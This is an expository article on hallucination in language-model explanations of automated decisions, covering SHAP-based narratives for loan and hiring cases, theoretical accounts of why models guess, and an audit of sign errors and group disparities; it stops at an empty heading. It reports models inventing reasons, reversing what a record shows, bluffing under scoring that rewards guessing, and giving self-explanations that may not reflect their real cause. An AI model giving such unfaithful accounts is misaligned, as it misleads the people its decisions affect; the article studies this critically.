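# Hallucination in Language-Model Explanations and the Trade-off Between Reliability and Flexibility

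## What an explanation of a model's output must be true to

Banks, schools, hospitals and employers use statistical models to score people. Those people often want to know why they got their score, and in some fields the law entitles them to an answer. Increasingly, that answer is written by a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. It writes fluently, but it sometimes gives a reason that nothing in the case supports. This is commonly called *hallucination*, a word that in everyday use covers any false or misleading output that a language model presents as fact. Explanations need a narrower definition: a hallucination is a statement that contradicts, or has no support in, whatever the explanation must be true to.

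An explanation of a refused loan could be true to the model that scored the applicant, to a table of numbers about that model, or to the facts about borrowers and their money. A sentence can easily be true to one of these and false to another. A designer can reduce hallucination by restricting what the language model may write, but this usually makes the text stiffer and less personal. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on which kind of falsehood it removes.

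### From prediction to prose

An explanation usually reaches its reader in three steps. A predictive model takes in the facts of a case and returns a score. An explanation method then probes the model on that case and produces an *explanation record*, a structured output such as a table of how far each fact moved the score. Finally a writer puts the record into words. The writer can be a simple program that fills blanks in a fixed text, or it can be a language model, in which case researchers call the result a *narrative*. (A language model can also explain its own answers with no separate record at all, which brings problems of its own.)

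An explanation of a model's output can be false because the record misdescribes the model, the text misdescribes the record, or the writer adds false background about the world.

The following case is constructed, and later sections return to it. Someone applies for a loan, and the bank's model predicts a default risk of 0.70. The average prediction, called the *baseline*, is 0.30. The bank refuses the loan, and the explanation method returns this record:

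| Fact about the application | Contribution to predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 48-month loan | +0.24 |
| Low checking balance | +0.14 |
| Loan amount | +0.10 |
| No known savings | −0.08 |
| Sum | +0.40 |

Each number is a *feature contribution*, where a feature is one input to the model. A plus sign means that the feature raised the predicted risk relative to the baseline, and a minus sign means that it lowered the risk. The four contributions sum to 0.40, and adding this to the baseline of 0.30 gives the predicted risk of 0.70.

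The last feature, having no known savings, lowered this applicant's predicted risk, though it would seem to count against a borrower. The same effect appears in real data. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) worked with German Credit, a widely used collection of loan records from the 1970s, and found that "no or unknown savings" pushed their model's predictions toward approval. Weaker language models tended to present it as a reason for refusal anyway.

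People started giving such tables to language models because lay readers could not use them. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) introduced the practice in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a description of the dataset, an explanation of what the contributions mean, the prediction, and the table for one case. They then asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made that prediction. In one of their surveys, 68 people answered questions about credit decisions, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a standard plot of the contributions. When asked to pick the best one-sentence summary of why a person got a good or poor assessment, 83.8% chose correctly with the story and 33.8% with the plot. When asked about the likely effect of changing two features, 64.7% answered correctly with the story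 and 48.5% with the plot. On a third question, which asked people to pick the statement that matched the story or plot, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

So prose helps people who cannot read the plot. But the survey compared prose only with a plot, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the language model's storytelling and how much a few plain sentences of fixed text would have achieved.

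### How the record can misdescribe the model

The contributions in the loan table are *SHAP values*, which have become the standard way to explain single predictions from tabular data. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them from game theory, where a Shapley value is a player's fair share of what a team has won. Here the features are the players, and what they divide is the gap between the baseline and the prediction. For a case $x$ with $n$ features, the model's prediction $f(x)$ splits up as

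$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i ,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the baseline and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. To find $\phi_i$, the method imagines revealing the features one at a time and records how far the prediction moves when feature $i$ comes to light. That movement depends on what is already known, so the method averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

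$N$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee's main theorem shows that, for a given $v$, only Shapley values satisfy the three properties they require: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and if the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its contribution does not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that the theorem does not determine which $v$ to use, and this choice affects the contributions.

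A toy model shows how much the record can depend on the way the method fills in missing inputs. Suppose the model uses only the length of a loan and predicts a risk of 0.6 for long loans and 0.2 for short ones. Half of all applicants want long loans, so the baseline is 0.4. Suppose also that every long loan is large and every short loan is small. An applicant with a long, large loan gets 0.6, which leaves 0.2 to divide between length and amount. To compute $v$ when only the amount is known, the method has to fill in the missing length. If it draws lengths from all applicants, knowing the amount doesn't change the average prediction, and the record is +0.20 for length and 0 for amount. If it draws only from applicants with equally large loans, the amount determines the length, and the record is +0.10 for each.

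Both records add up, and the theorem covers both. But the second leads to the explanation "the amount you asked for counted against you", even though the model ignores the amount. This makes it a poor guide for the applicant, who could ask for a smaller loan over the same long term and get exactly the same score. The record still has some merit, because the amount does carry information about what the model will predict.

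*Post-hoc* methods, which explain a prediction after a model has made it, share other weaknesses. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025) note in *LLMs for Explainable AI* that a slight change in the input can alter the explanation considerably without changing the prediction, and that these methods do not fully capture a model's internal workings. A written explanation that reproduces a method's output perfectly still has these weaknesses.

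A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change to the input, ideally the smallest one, that would change the model's decision. When an image classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, Martens and colleagues blurred parts of the picture one by one and found that blurring the cloud changed the classification. The claim that a particular change alters the output is narrow, but it is easier to trust because anyone with access to the model can test it.

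SHAP values do not supply that information, although they are easy to misread that way. Without the 0.24 for the 48-month loan, the remaining numbers add up to 0.46, but that is not the risk the model would predict for a shorter loan. The 0.24 is an average over many partly filled-in versions of the application. Nobody has run the model on an application for a 24-month loan, so an explanation that gives 0.46 as the applicant's risk with a shorter loan has no support in the record.

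### Contradicting the record and adding to it

*Faithfulness* is agreement between an explanation and the thing it claims to describe, so the word means little until someone names that thing. In studies of narratives, it nearly always means faithfulness to the record, because the record is what researchers can check. *Plausibility* is how believable an explanation sounds, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to anything.

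For the constructed loan, this sentence is faithful to the record:

> The 48-month term raised your estimated risk the most, followed by your low checking balance and the amount you asked for. Having no known savings lowered it somewhat.

This one is not:

> The length of the loan, your low checking balance and your lack of savings all counted against you.

The second sentence is shorter and probably more convincing, since it matches what most people expect of lenders. But it reverses the direction of the savings feature and turns "no known savings" into a lack of savings, when the bank may have no information. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the record a *plausible falsehood*.

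Researchers can check for contradictions of this sort, and they usually use three measures. *Value accuracy* is the share of features whose value a narrative gets right (48 months rather than 36), *sign accuracy* is the share whose direction it gets right, and *rank accuracy* is the share it puts in the right order of importance. Even the paper by Martens and colleagues that introduced narratives contains a value error. Its table lists the sample loan applicant's housing as "rent", but GPT-4's narrative puts the applicant in "their own house". Martens and colleagues used the first response GPT-4 gave instead of selecting their examples, so the error is a fair sample of what an unchecked narrative can contain.

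Additions are harder to deal with. In the lighthouse case, the record contained only the fact that blurring the cloud changed the classification. GPT-4's narrative suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. That could well be right, but nothing in the record supports or contradicts it. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, therefore check only what a narrative takes from the SHAP table against the table. They treat the general knowledge that the language model adds as *assumptions*, for which they need other measures. Five of the data scientists whom Martens and colleagues surveyed raised the same concern about assumptions, and one complained of "postulating beyond the facts".

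Banning additions outright would be too strict. Someone who reads that a 48-month term raised their risk will want to know why length should matter, and the record doesn't contain the reason. Martens and colleagues practically asked for additions when they prompted for a plausible story about why the model *could* have made its prediction. But a reader cannot tell the added sentence from the reported one, since both are written with the same confidence.

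A narrative can get a perfect faithfulness score and still give unsupported advice. Van den Bulck and colleagues print the full text that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a German Credit applicant much like the constructed one, with a predicted risk of 70%, a 48-month loan and a low checking balance. The narrative scored 100% on value, sign and rank, but it also advises the applicant to consider asking for a smaller loan. The prompt had supplied SHAP values for only three features, and the loan amount was not among them, so the language model had no evidence that the amount had raised this applicant's risk. The score is correct for what it measures, but it doesn't cover advice, which is the part of the letter that an applicant is most likely to act on.

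### Faithful to the record, false of the world

The odd finding about savings in German Credit comes from mislabeled data. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same data, the popular version "suffers from severe errors in the coding information". Fabris and colleagues (2022) give the corrected codes in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. The savings code labeled "unknown / no savings account" in the popular version actually stands for savings of 1,000 Deutsche Mark or more, and the code for "no checking account" stands for a balance of 200 Mark or more. So the predictive models had correctly picked up that people with money in the bank are safer borrowers, but the wrong labels made this pattern look nonsensical. The old labels are still in use. *SAFES* (2024), a paper on generating synthetic data, prints them in its description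 of the dataset, and Van den Bulck and colleagues also used the older release.

A narrative that told such a borrower "your lack of savings worked in your favour" would be faithful to the record but wrong about the borrower. A narrative that said a lack of savings raised the risk would contradict the record and also be wrong about the borrower. This makes the language models' errors on German Credit somewhat less serious, because they reflected a sound assumption about savings and the label was wrong. The output still misreported the input, though, and in a dataset with correct labels the same kind of error would hide a real but unexpected pattern.

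Explanations can also misstate baselines. The German data contain 700 good loans and 300 bad ones, but the compilers deliberately over-represented bad loans. A writer who adds that three in ten borrowers default is wrongly treating the proportion in the sample as the default rate among borrowers in general.

Comparing the text with the record will not catch errors like these, because the two agree. Someone has to check the labels and the data before any writing starts. In the constructed loan case, the labels and contributions are correct by assumption, so any fault is in the writing.

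### How much the writer may choose

Methods of producing an explanation differ in how much they leave to the writer. The strictest is the *template*, a text that people fix in advance, with slots that a program fills from the record. *Retrieval grounding*, also called retrieval-augmented generation, is less strict. A program fetches passages from a chosen collection, such as a bank's lending rules, and the language model writes from those. *Free writing* is the least strict. The language model gets the record and some instructions, then selects the content, the wording and any background to add.

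## Why language models give reasons the evidence does not contain

When a language model writes freely, it has to supply whatever the record lacks, such as why a long loan is risky. There is a fairly good theoretical explanation for errors in what it adds. Errors about what the record clearly states, such as whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, need a different explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from experiments published in 2025 and 2026.

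### Guessing at facts that follow no pattern

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such answers to *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which developers then refine into a usable assistant.

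Their argument compares writing with an easier task. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the source of the training text and half of them plausible errors picked at random, and label each one valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can attempt it: look up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and label the statement valid if that probability exceeds a threshold. A model that labels badly must also write errors, because

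$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta .$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the base model writes an error.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that it mislabels in the Is-It-Valid problem.
- $\mathcal V$ is the set of valid statements, $\mathcal E$ is the set of plausible errors, and the bars mean the number of statements in each. The labeling threshold is $1/|\mathcal E|$.
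- $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. Add up the probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold, do the same with the probabilities in the source of the training text, and $\delta$ is the difference.

The derivation of the bound starts from twice the labeling error, which equals the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of valid text below it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal E|$ in the model, so the share of errors there cannot exceed the probability that the model writes one of them. The share of valid text below the threshold is within $\delta$ of the total probability that the model assigns to statements there. Valid statements below the threshold each get at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so together they account for no more than $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of that total, and errors account for the rest. Adding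 these terms and rearranging gives the bound.

The bound can be very close to the true error rate. Suppose the training data omit someone's date of birth, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. It then writes a wrong date with probability 364/365. When the model is used as a labeler, every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, including the right one. It therefore mislabels the whole valid half of the mixture, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date exceeds the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. With one valid date and 364 errors, the bound is 363/364, slightly below the true error rate.

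A badly calibrated model could escape the bound, but pretraining works against bad calibration. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling that probability would reduce the pretraining loss, and ordinary training tends to make improvements this simple.

An estimate devised by Alan Turing helps show how many facts are like the missing birthday. It uses the share of a sample that consists of items seen exactly once to approximate the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues use it to show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the training data contain no errors. This result applies to arbitrary facts like birthdays, which a model can't work out from other people's birthdays. Spelling is different because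 it follows patterns, so language models rarely misspell.

When a model explains a lending decision, common background knowledge is safer to add than specific facts. The model has seen many times that lenders regard long loans as riskier. One bank's policy on loan terms is much more like a person's birthday, a specific fact the model may have seen rarely or never. If the model adds "our guidelines favor terms under 24 months" to a narrative, it is guessing unless the prompt contains the guidelines.

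### Why refined models still guess

The bound applies to base models and does not imply that every language model must err. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would imitate human text poorly and be about as flexible as a template.

Refinement after pretraining could therefore teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of its best guess has an expected score of 0.2 points if it guesses and zero if it abstains, so it should always guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

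Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question. For a target of $t$, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At 90%, that is nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. They analyzed the incentives that scoring rules create, but did not train models under different rules to compare how often the models hallucinate. Explanation systems reward the same bluffing when a prompt requires a reason for every decision and a reviewer marks down any letter without one.

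### The price of breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) point out in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a system that only writes "I am a language model" never hallucinates. The difficulty is to be right while also having *breadth*, their term for covering the full range of things worth saying.

Kalavasis and colleagues study this in an abstract setting. The set of all valid statements is unknown, but it is one of a known list of candidate sets. A program sees more and more examples from the true set and has to produce new members of it. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown that, for any countable list of candidates, a program can eventually write only valid statements, even when it can never work out which candidate is the true one. Their program does this by narrowing what it writes, and they left open whether a better program could also stay broad. Kalavasis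 and colleagues proved that, for most lists of candidates, no program can do both within a large class of models that includes those that predict the next word.

A constructed example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the set of valid outputs is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some negative number upward, and the examples so far go down to −7. A program designed only to avoid errors can offer a number larger than any it has seen, which is valid in every case. A program designed for breadth must either include or exclude −8. Excluding it misses valid output if the true set contains all whole numbers, but including it is an error if the true set starts at −7. However many valid examples arrive, there is always a lowest one so far, and the same doubt applies to the number below it.

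A single rejected −8 would settle the question. More generally, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a program that also sees examples marked as invalid can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list. The theorem therefore limits systems that learn only from valid text, and telling a system when it is wrong can remove that limit.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends the analysis to programs that may err some of the time. For every permitted error rate and every level of breadth, some collection of candidates allows that combination but nothing stricter. Researchers do not yet know when a higher error rate allows more breadth. The theory shows that reliability and flexibility can conflict, but a designer cannot use it to calculate how much reliability to give up for a given gain in flexibility.

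A related result drops calibration from the argument. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define *innovation* as giving any probability at all to statements outside the training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since they assume that the training data are true. They prove that the reverse is almost always the case as well. Let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of statements that the training data do not contain. If a model innovates, it hallucinates with probability at least

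$$1-\frac{K}{|U|}.$$

Das and Srivastava's proof starts with one unseen statement that the model might write. At most $K$ of the $|U|$ unseen statements are true, and the proof assumes that each is equally likely to be true, so the chance that this one is true is at most $K/|U|$. If no more than one in a million unseen statements is true, this one is almost certainly false. A companion bound implies that, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new output would then be false. Neither bound depends on the size of the training set, so more data cannot help a model that keeps innovating at the same rate.

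One test of the idea used very simple models that choose each word from the few words before it, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. People and language models judged whether each output could pass as a review, and the rate of failures closely tracked the rate of innovation. It is unclear whether this carries over to modern language models, and there is good reason to doubt it, because the proof assumes that nothing a model has learned makes one unseen statement more likely than another. That assumption fails for a model that has learned arithmetic, which can write a correct sum that nobody has written before.

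### When the facts are in the prompt

The same assumption fails for narratives. Every narrative is new text, so it counts as innovation, but the prompt contains a table that determines which sentences about the case are true. A model can copy a minus sign from that table without having seen the applicant in its training data. The statistical account explains why a model makes up a bank's guidelines, but it does much less to explain why a model would report that a feature hurt an applicant when it helped.

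Kalai and colleagues classify errors that contradict the prompt separately, as *intrinsic* hallucinations. Their example is counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. They attribute this to the model being poor at the task, since DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right. In the audit below, reversed signs mostly go in one direction. A model that was only poor at the task would be more likely to make errors in both directions, so the pattern suggests that what a model has learned about the world competes with the information in the prompt.

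Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this competition on single words. The design borrows from the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. A prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor", using only that definition. The correct answer is "forest", and the tempting one is "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a more neutral word, such as "class". Wang compared how strongly the model preferred "forest" to "hospital" in each case:

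$$\Delta = S_{\text{neutral}}-S_{\text{conflict}},\qquad S=\log P(\text{forest})-\log P(\text{hospital}).$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the familiar meaning of "doctor" weakened the preference for the right answer. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model, $S$ fell from 16.78 to 8.03, so "forest" went from about 19 million times as likely as "hospital" to about 3,000 times as likely. The model would still almost certainly answer correctly, so a test that counts only right answers would not detect the effect.

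All 11 open models that Wang tested showed interference on average. In three of the four kinds of redefinition, interference was greater where the model's ordinary preference for the familiar answer was stronger. The exception was redefining a word as its opposite, as in "small means big". Interference there was weakest, and the strength of the old association did not predict it. Opposites are the closest match to a minus sign where one would expect a plus, so the experiment supports the general mechanism better than it predicts reversed signs. (The questions about opposites also had a different wording, which may have contributed.)

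Wang then examined the internal activity of five of the smaller models, using the opposites. Copying this activity from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question restored between 92% and 106% of the lost preference. When the activity for the new meaning came from a different item, the recovery was smaller in every case, even though support for the familiar answer still fell. The model therefore has to maintain support for the supplied meaning as well as suppress the old association.

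Experiments with whole facts initially seem more reassuring, because some models almost always follow the supplied text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by a sentence with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4%.

The models were less likely to follow a sentence that contradicted what they knew if they had already answered the question from memory. When that sentence came in the next turn of the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 85.1% of the time and DeepSeek V3 53.4%. The models followed it less often when the subject was better known. Claude did so for 95.3% of the obscure subjects and 71.7% of the famous ones.

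Instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, telling the models to use only the document brought every model to 100%. Telling them to rely on their own knowledge, with the same sentence still in the prompt, cut the figure to 6.1% for GPT-5.5 and 7.6% for Claude, but only to 70.8% for DeepSeek V3.

Models sometimes contradict a table, even though an instruction can make them follow a false sentence every time. They probably followed the false sentences so consistently because Jeripity Venkata's questions required only copying. For example, the sentence "The director of *Interstellar* is Brian Singer" contains the full answer to who directed the film.

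In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the conflict between a passage and the model's belief the same. They identified the answer each of six models consistently gave to a question, then wrote passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. In one absurd passage, a dance party made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The conflict did little harm when the task was to copy out the relevant sentence. When the models had to understand the passage and explain their choice of answer, all six did worse with contradicting passages, even though they were told to ignore their own beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the widest gap, about 31 points between agreeing and absurd passages. Repeating the passage in the prompt helped with this task.

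The conflict also affects models that grade other models. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check an answer against a reference. The answer correctly reproduced a passage that recommended treating a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other.

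Together, these experiments suggest that a narrative should mostly report values correctly, because the model can copy a loan term of 48 months straight from the table. But it has to turn a minus sign into a statement about why something helped, and it may draw on the many accounts of what usually helps in its training data.

### The audit of 2,000 narratives

Van den Bulck and colleagues ran the largest test of this so far, in the paper that supplied the earlier German Credit examples. They used four public datasets: German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. For each, they trained a model to predict a bad outcome and linked the prediction to a decision. For example, a risky applicant is refused a loan, and a student who looks likely to fail must take extra classes. From each dataset, they took 100 people who received the unfavorable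 decision and had five language models explain the decision to them.

The prompt contained the person's details, typical values among people who got the favorable decision, the predicted probability, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. Each narrative had to explain, in at most 250 words, why the decision was made, how each of the three features contributed, and what the person should do next. The main comparison used 2,000 narratives, one for each combination of model and person.

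Van den Bulck and colleagues scored the narratives using the extraction method from *How good is my story?*. A separate language model, Grok 4.20, read each narrative without seeing the record and listed its values, signs and ranking. A program then compared the list with the record. They checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. Only one of the six mistakes concerned a sign, and 100 narratives contain up to 300 signs, so extraction errors cannot explain the low sign scores. They could still make comparisons unreliable between models that differ by a point or less.

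| Model | Value accuracy (%) | Sign accuracy (%) | Rank accuracy (%) | Sign accuracy on German Credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |

Every model stated at least 90% of the values correctly on every dataset. The predicted probability, another number that a model can copy, was correct in every narrative except some that Ministral wrote about Saudi employees. The models differed most on signs, where the best scored 27 points higher than the worst.

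This gap is too wide for one error rate to describe language models in general. Faithfulness to the record roughly rose with price, which ranged from $0.10 to $7.50 per million tokens (word pieces) of output. Organizations that run a small model on their own computers to protect applicants' privacy are therefore using one of the less reliable models.

The table also provides little evidence about the newest models. Van den Bulck and colleagues generated the narratives at the end of October 2026, but GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. They used the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to check their own manuscript but did not test it as a narrative writer. Newer models would probably reverse fewer signs, given how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 already does, but the audit cannot confirm that. It also used a single prompt and one narrative per case, so it does not show how much the weaker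 models could have improved with better instructions.

In the audit, 86% of the sign errors presented a feature that had counted in the person's favor as a reason for the decision against them. If the models had confused the signs at random, the opposite error would have been much more common. The two smallest models misdescribed between 51% and 59% of favorable features in this way, which is about the error rate expected from random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed 3%.

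German Credit exaggerates the problem somewhat. Three values that sound bad but lowered the predicted risk accounted for 43% of the sign errors on that dataset: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and having a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. The first two are the mislabeled codes described earlier. But the same models also reversed signs on the other datasets, and GPT-4o mini got only 64.0% of the signs right for the Saudi employees.

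### Expectation against the record

The clearest case involves those employees, whose likelihood of quitting the predictive model estimated. A high estimate meant no promotion. Having one to five years of work experience lowered the estimate for every employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed this effect in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That is a sensible belief about employees, but it is the opposite of what the record showed.

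Expectations affected the ranking too. In German Credit narratives, GPT-4o mini put the applicant's checking account first regardless of its actual rank, perhaps because one would expect a bank to look there first. Van den Bulck and colleagues note that *How good is my story?* had already reported that language models "correct" counterintuitive signs to match intuition.

In this pattern, the model gives a ready-made reason that the record contradicts. In the student data, a different problem appeared, where the record contained no reason for the decision. For a third of the students, all three of the most important features pointed toward passing, yet the decision was to give them extra classes. This is possible because the threshold for extra classes was a predicted 10% chance of failing, and a student can have three strong points in their favor and still be above it.

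An accurate letter would have to tell such a student that their main characteristics all counted in their favor and that the school sets a low bar for intervening. But Ministral and Mistral Large often described these strengths as weaknesses. For example, they wrote "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class.

GPT-4o mini went further with the Saudi employees. It sometimes replaced an employee's actual value with the one most common among promoted employees, then based a criticism on the false value. For example, employees who had received job offers from other companies read that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might point to a lack of confidence in their current role.

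These cases resemble the exam question that gives no credit for a blank. The prompt required the narrative to explain why the decision was made, with no option to answer that the three listed features do not explain it. Adding that option might prevent some of the inventions, as might including the threshold's role in the record as a separate reason. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested neither change. They chose low thresholds partly to get enough unfavorable decisions to study, so other systems may produce fewer of these cases. However, systems that screen for rare but serious outcomes often have low thresholds and would have the same problem.

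### How errors that ignore groups still hurt some groups more

The law prohibits discrimination based on *protected attributes* such as sex, age, race and health, and the predictive models did not use them. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether the narratives still treated groups differently. They generated each narrative with the person's protected attributes in the prompt, again without them, and again with one of them changed and everything else the same.

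Sign errors were much more common for some groups than for others. In its narratives about Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. It did so for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older employees.

The altered prompts contradict the suspicion that the model treats women and young people differently, at least for age. When the prompt presented young employees as older, accuracy stayed about the same, at 32%. Accuracy was twice as high for employees who really were older and had the work histories to match, so the model was reacting to the work histories.

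A model can be right less often for women than for men even if it is not given anyone's sex. In the data, 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. Suppose a model reverses the sign in 95% of the cases with that value and in 10% of all others. It will be right for about 45% of the women and 68% of the men, because women have the value it usually gets wrong about twice as often.

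The invented reasons followed the same pattern. Students in poor health were more likely to have three favorable features (44%, against 25% of those in good health), so the model's tendency to find fault affected them more often. When the prompt left out health, Ministral got 56% of the signs right for students in poor health and 75% for the others.

Hiding protected attributes from the language model, a common remedy, cannot prevent errors that the other features cause. In one comparison, GPT-4o mini misstated the employees' record of outside job offers more often with the attributes hidden (20 of 38 cases) than with them shown (6 of 38). Using a model that made fewer errors did help. Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant differences in faithfulness to the record between groups or between versions of the prompt, and none of them involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

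### What changes when the prompt reveals race or health

More faithful models do not solve every problem, because people can still be treated differently in what a narrative mentions, even when every sign is correct. Here the protected attributes themselves accounted for most of the difference.

In the clearest example, a straightforward hallucination, GPT-4o mini mentioned students' health even though the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used it. It did so in 28% of its narratives for students in poor health and 2% of those for students in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, it presented health as something that affected the outcome, a reason the prompt had ruled out. Changing only a student's stated health from good to bad raised the share of narratives that mentioned it from 2% to 44%.

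Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no part in the decision. When the prompt presented the same non-white applicants as white, the figure dropped to 10%. The assurance was true, but it used up some of the narrative's 250 words. Narratives that contained it mentioned 11% of the applicant's less important features, compared with 24% in the others, so non-white applicants, who got the assurance most often, learned less about their own cases.

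GPT-4.1 also wrote slightly less positive narratives for boys than for girls, and calling a girl a boy in the prompt removed her advantage. This evidence is weaker than the health and race findings because the differences in tone were small and Van den Bulck and colleagues measured them by counting positive and negative words from a list made for product reviews.

Leaving protected attributes out of the prompt removed most of the differences in mentions and tone, while using a more faithful model removed the differences in sign errors. Only the two most expensive models, with the attributes left out, showed no significant difference between groups. Each group comparison used 100 people per dataset, sometimes split very unequally, so it could have missed smaller differences. Leaving out the attributes also limits personalization, since a model that is not given a reader's age or health cannot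 take either into account in its advice.

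## When a language model explains its own answer

Suppose the bank in the constructed loan case replaces its scoring model with a language model, which refuses the loan and writes a letter giving its reasons. Nobody has run an explanation method, so there is no table of contributions, and the checks that compare a narrative with its record can't be used. The letter is a *self-explanation*, a language model's account of why it gave its answer.

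A language model explains its own answer in the same way it writes any other text, often after the answer has been given. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes explaining as a separate computation in which the model runs again with its answer as part of the input, with no guarantee that this second run uses whatever drove the first. If the model refused a loan, for example, it could work backward from "refused" to the reasons lenders usually give. Narratives drift toward such stock reasons even when the record in the prompt contradicts them, and a self-explanation has no record to constrain it.

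### Three questions about a stated reason

Suppose the letter reads, "I refused the loan because the 48-month term is long and your checking balance is low." A reader can ask whether those facts are true, whether they support a refusal, and whether they caused this one.

A clerk can settle the first question by looking at the application, and a loan officer can settle the second from the bank's lending rules. Neither can settle the third. If the model would also have refused a 12-month loan to the same applicant with a full account, because of a foreign-sounding name, then the letter is accurate and reasonable but wrong about the decision. The opposite can happen too. A model that misreads 48 months as 84 and refuses for that reason may report it honestly, and the letter is then faithful to the decision while its facts are false. (Citations raise the same problem, since a model can cite a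 passage that supports its answer without having used it.)

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the first and third questions on small open models. Each model read short profiles of several candidates, such as films, and picked the one that answered a question. It also named something as missing from the profile of a candidate it had ruled out. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact.

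When a complaint about a missing fact was true, Rastogi added a sentence with that fact and asked again. Llama-3.1-8B's stated reason for ruling out the film *The Hole in the Wall* was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. After Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. It kept its original choice when the added sentence was irrelevant but similar in length, so the stated reason did matter in that case.

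When three models chose among four candidates, the missing fact affected their choice more than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the first three when they chose among six candidates.

### From hidden hints to influential concepts

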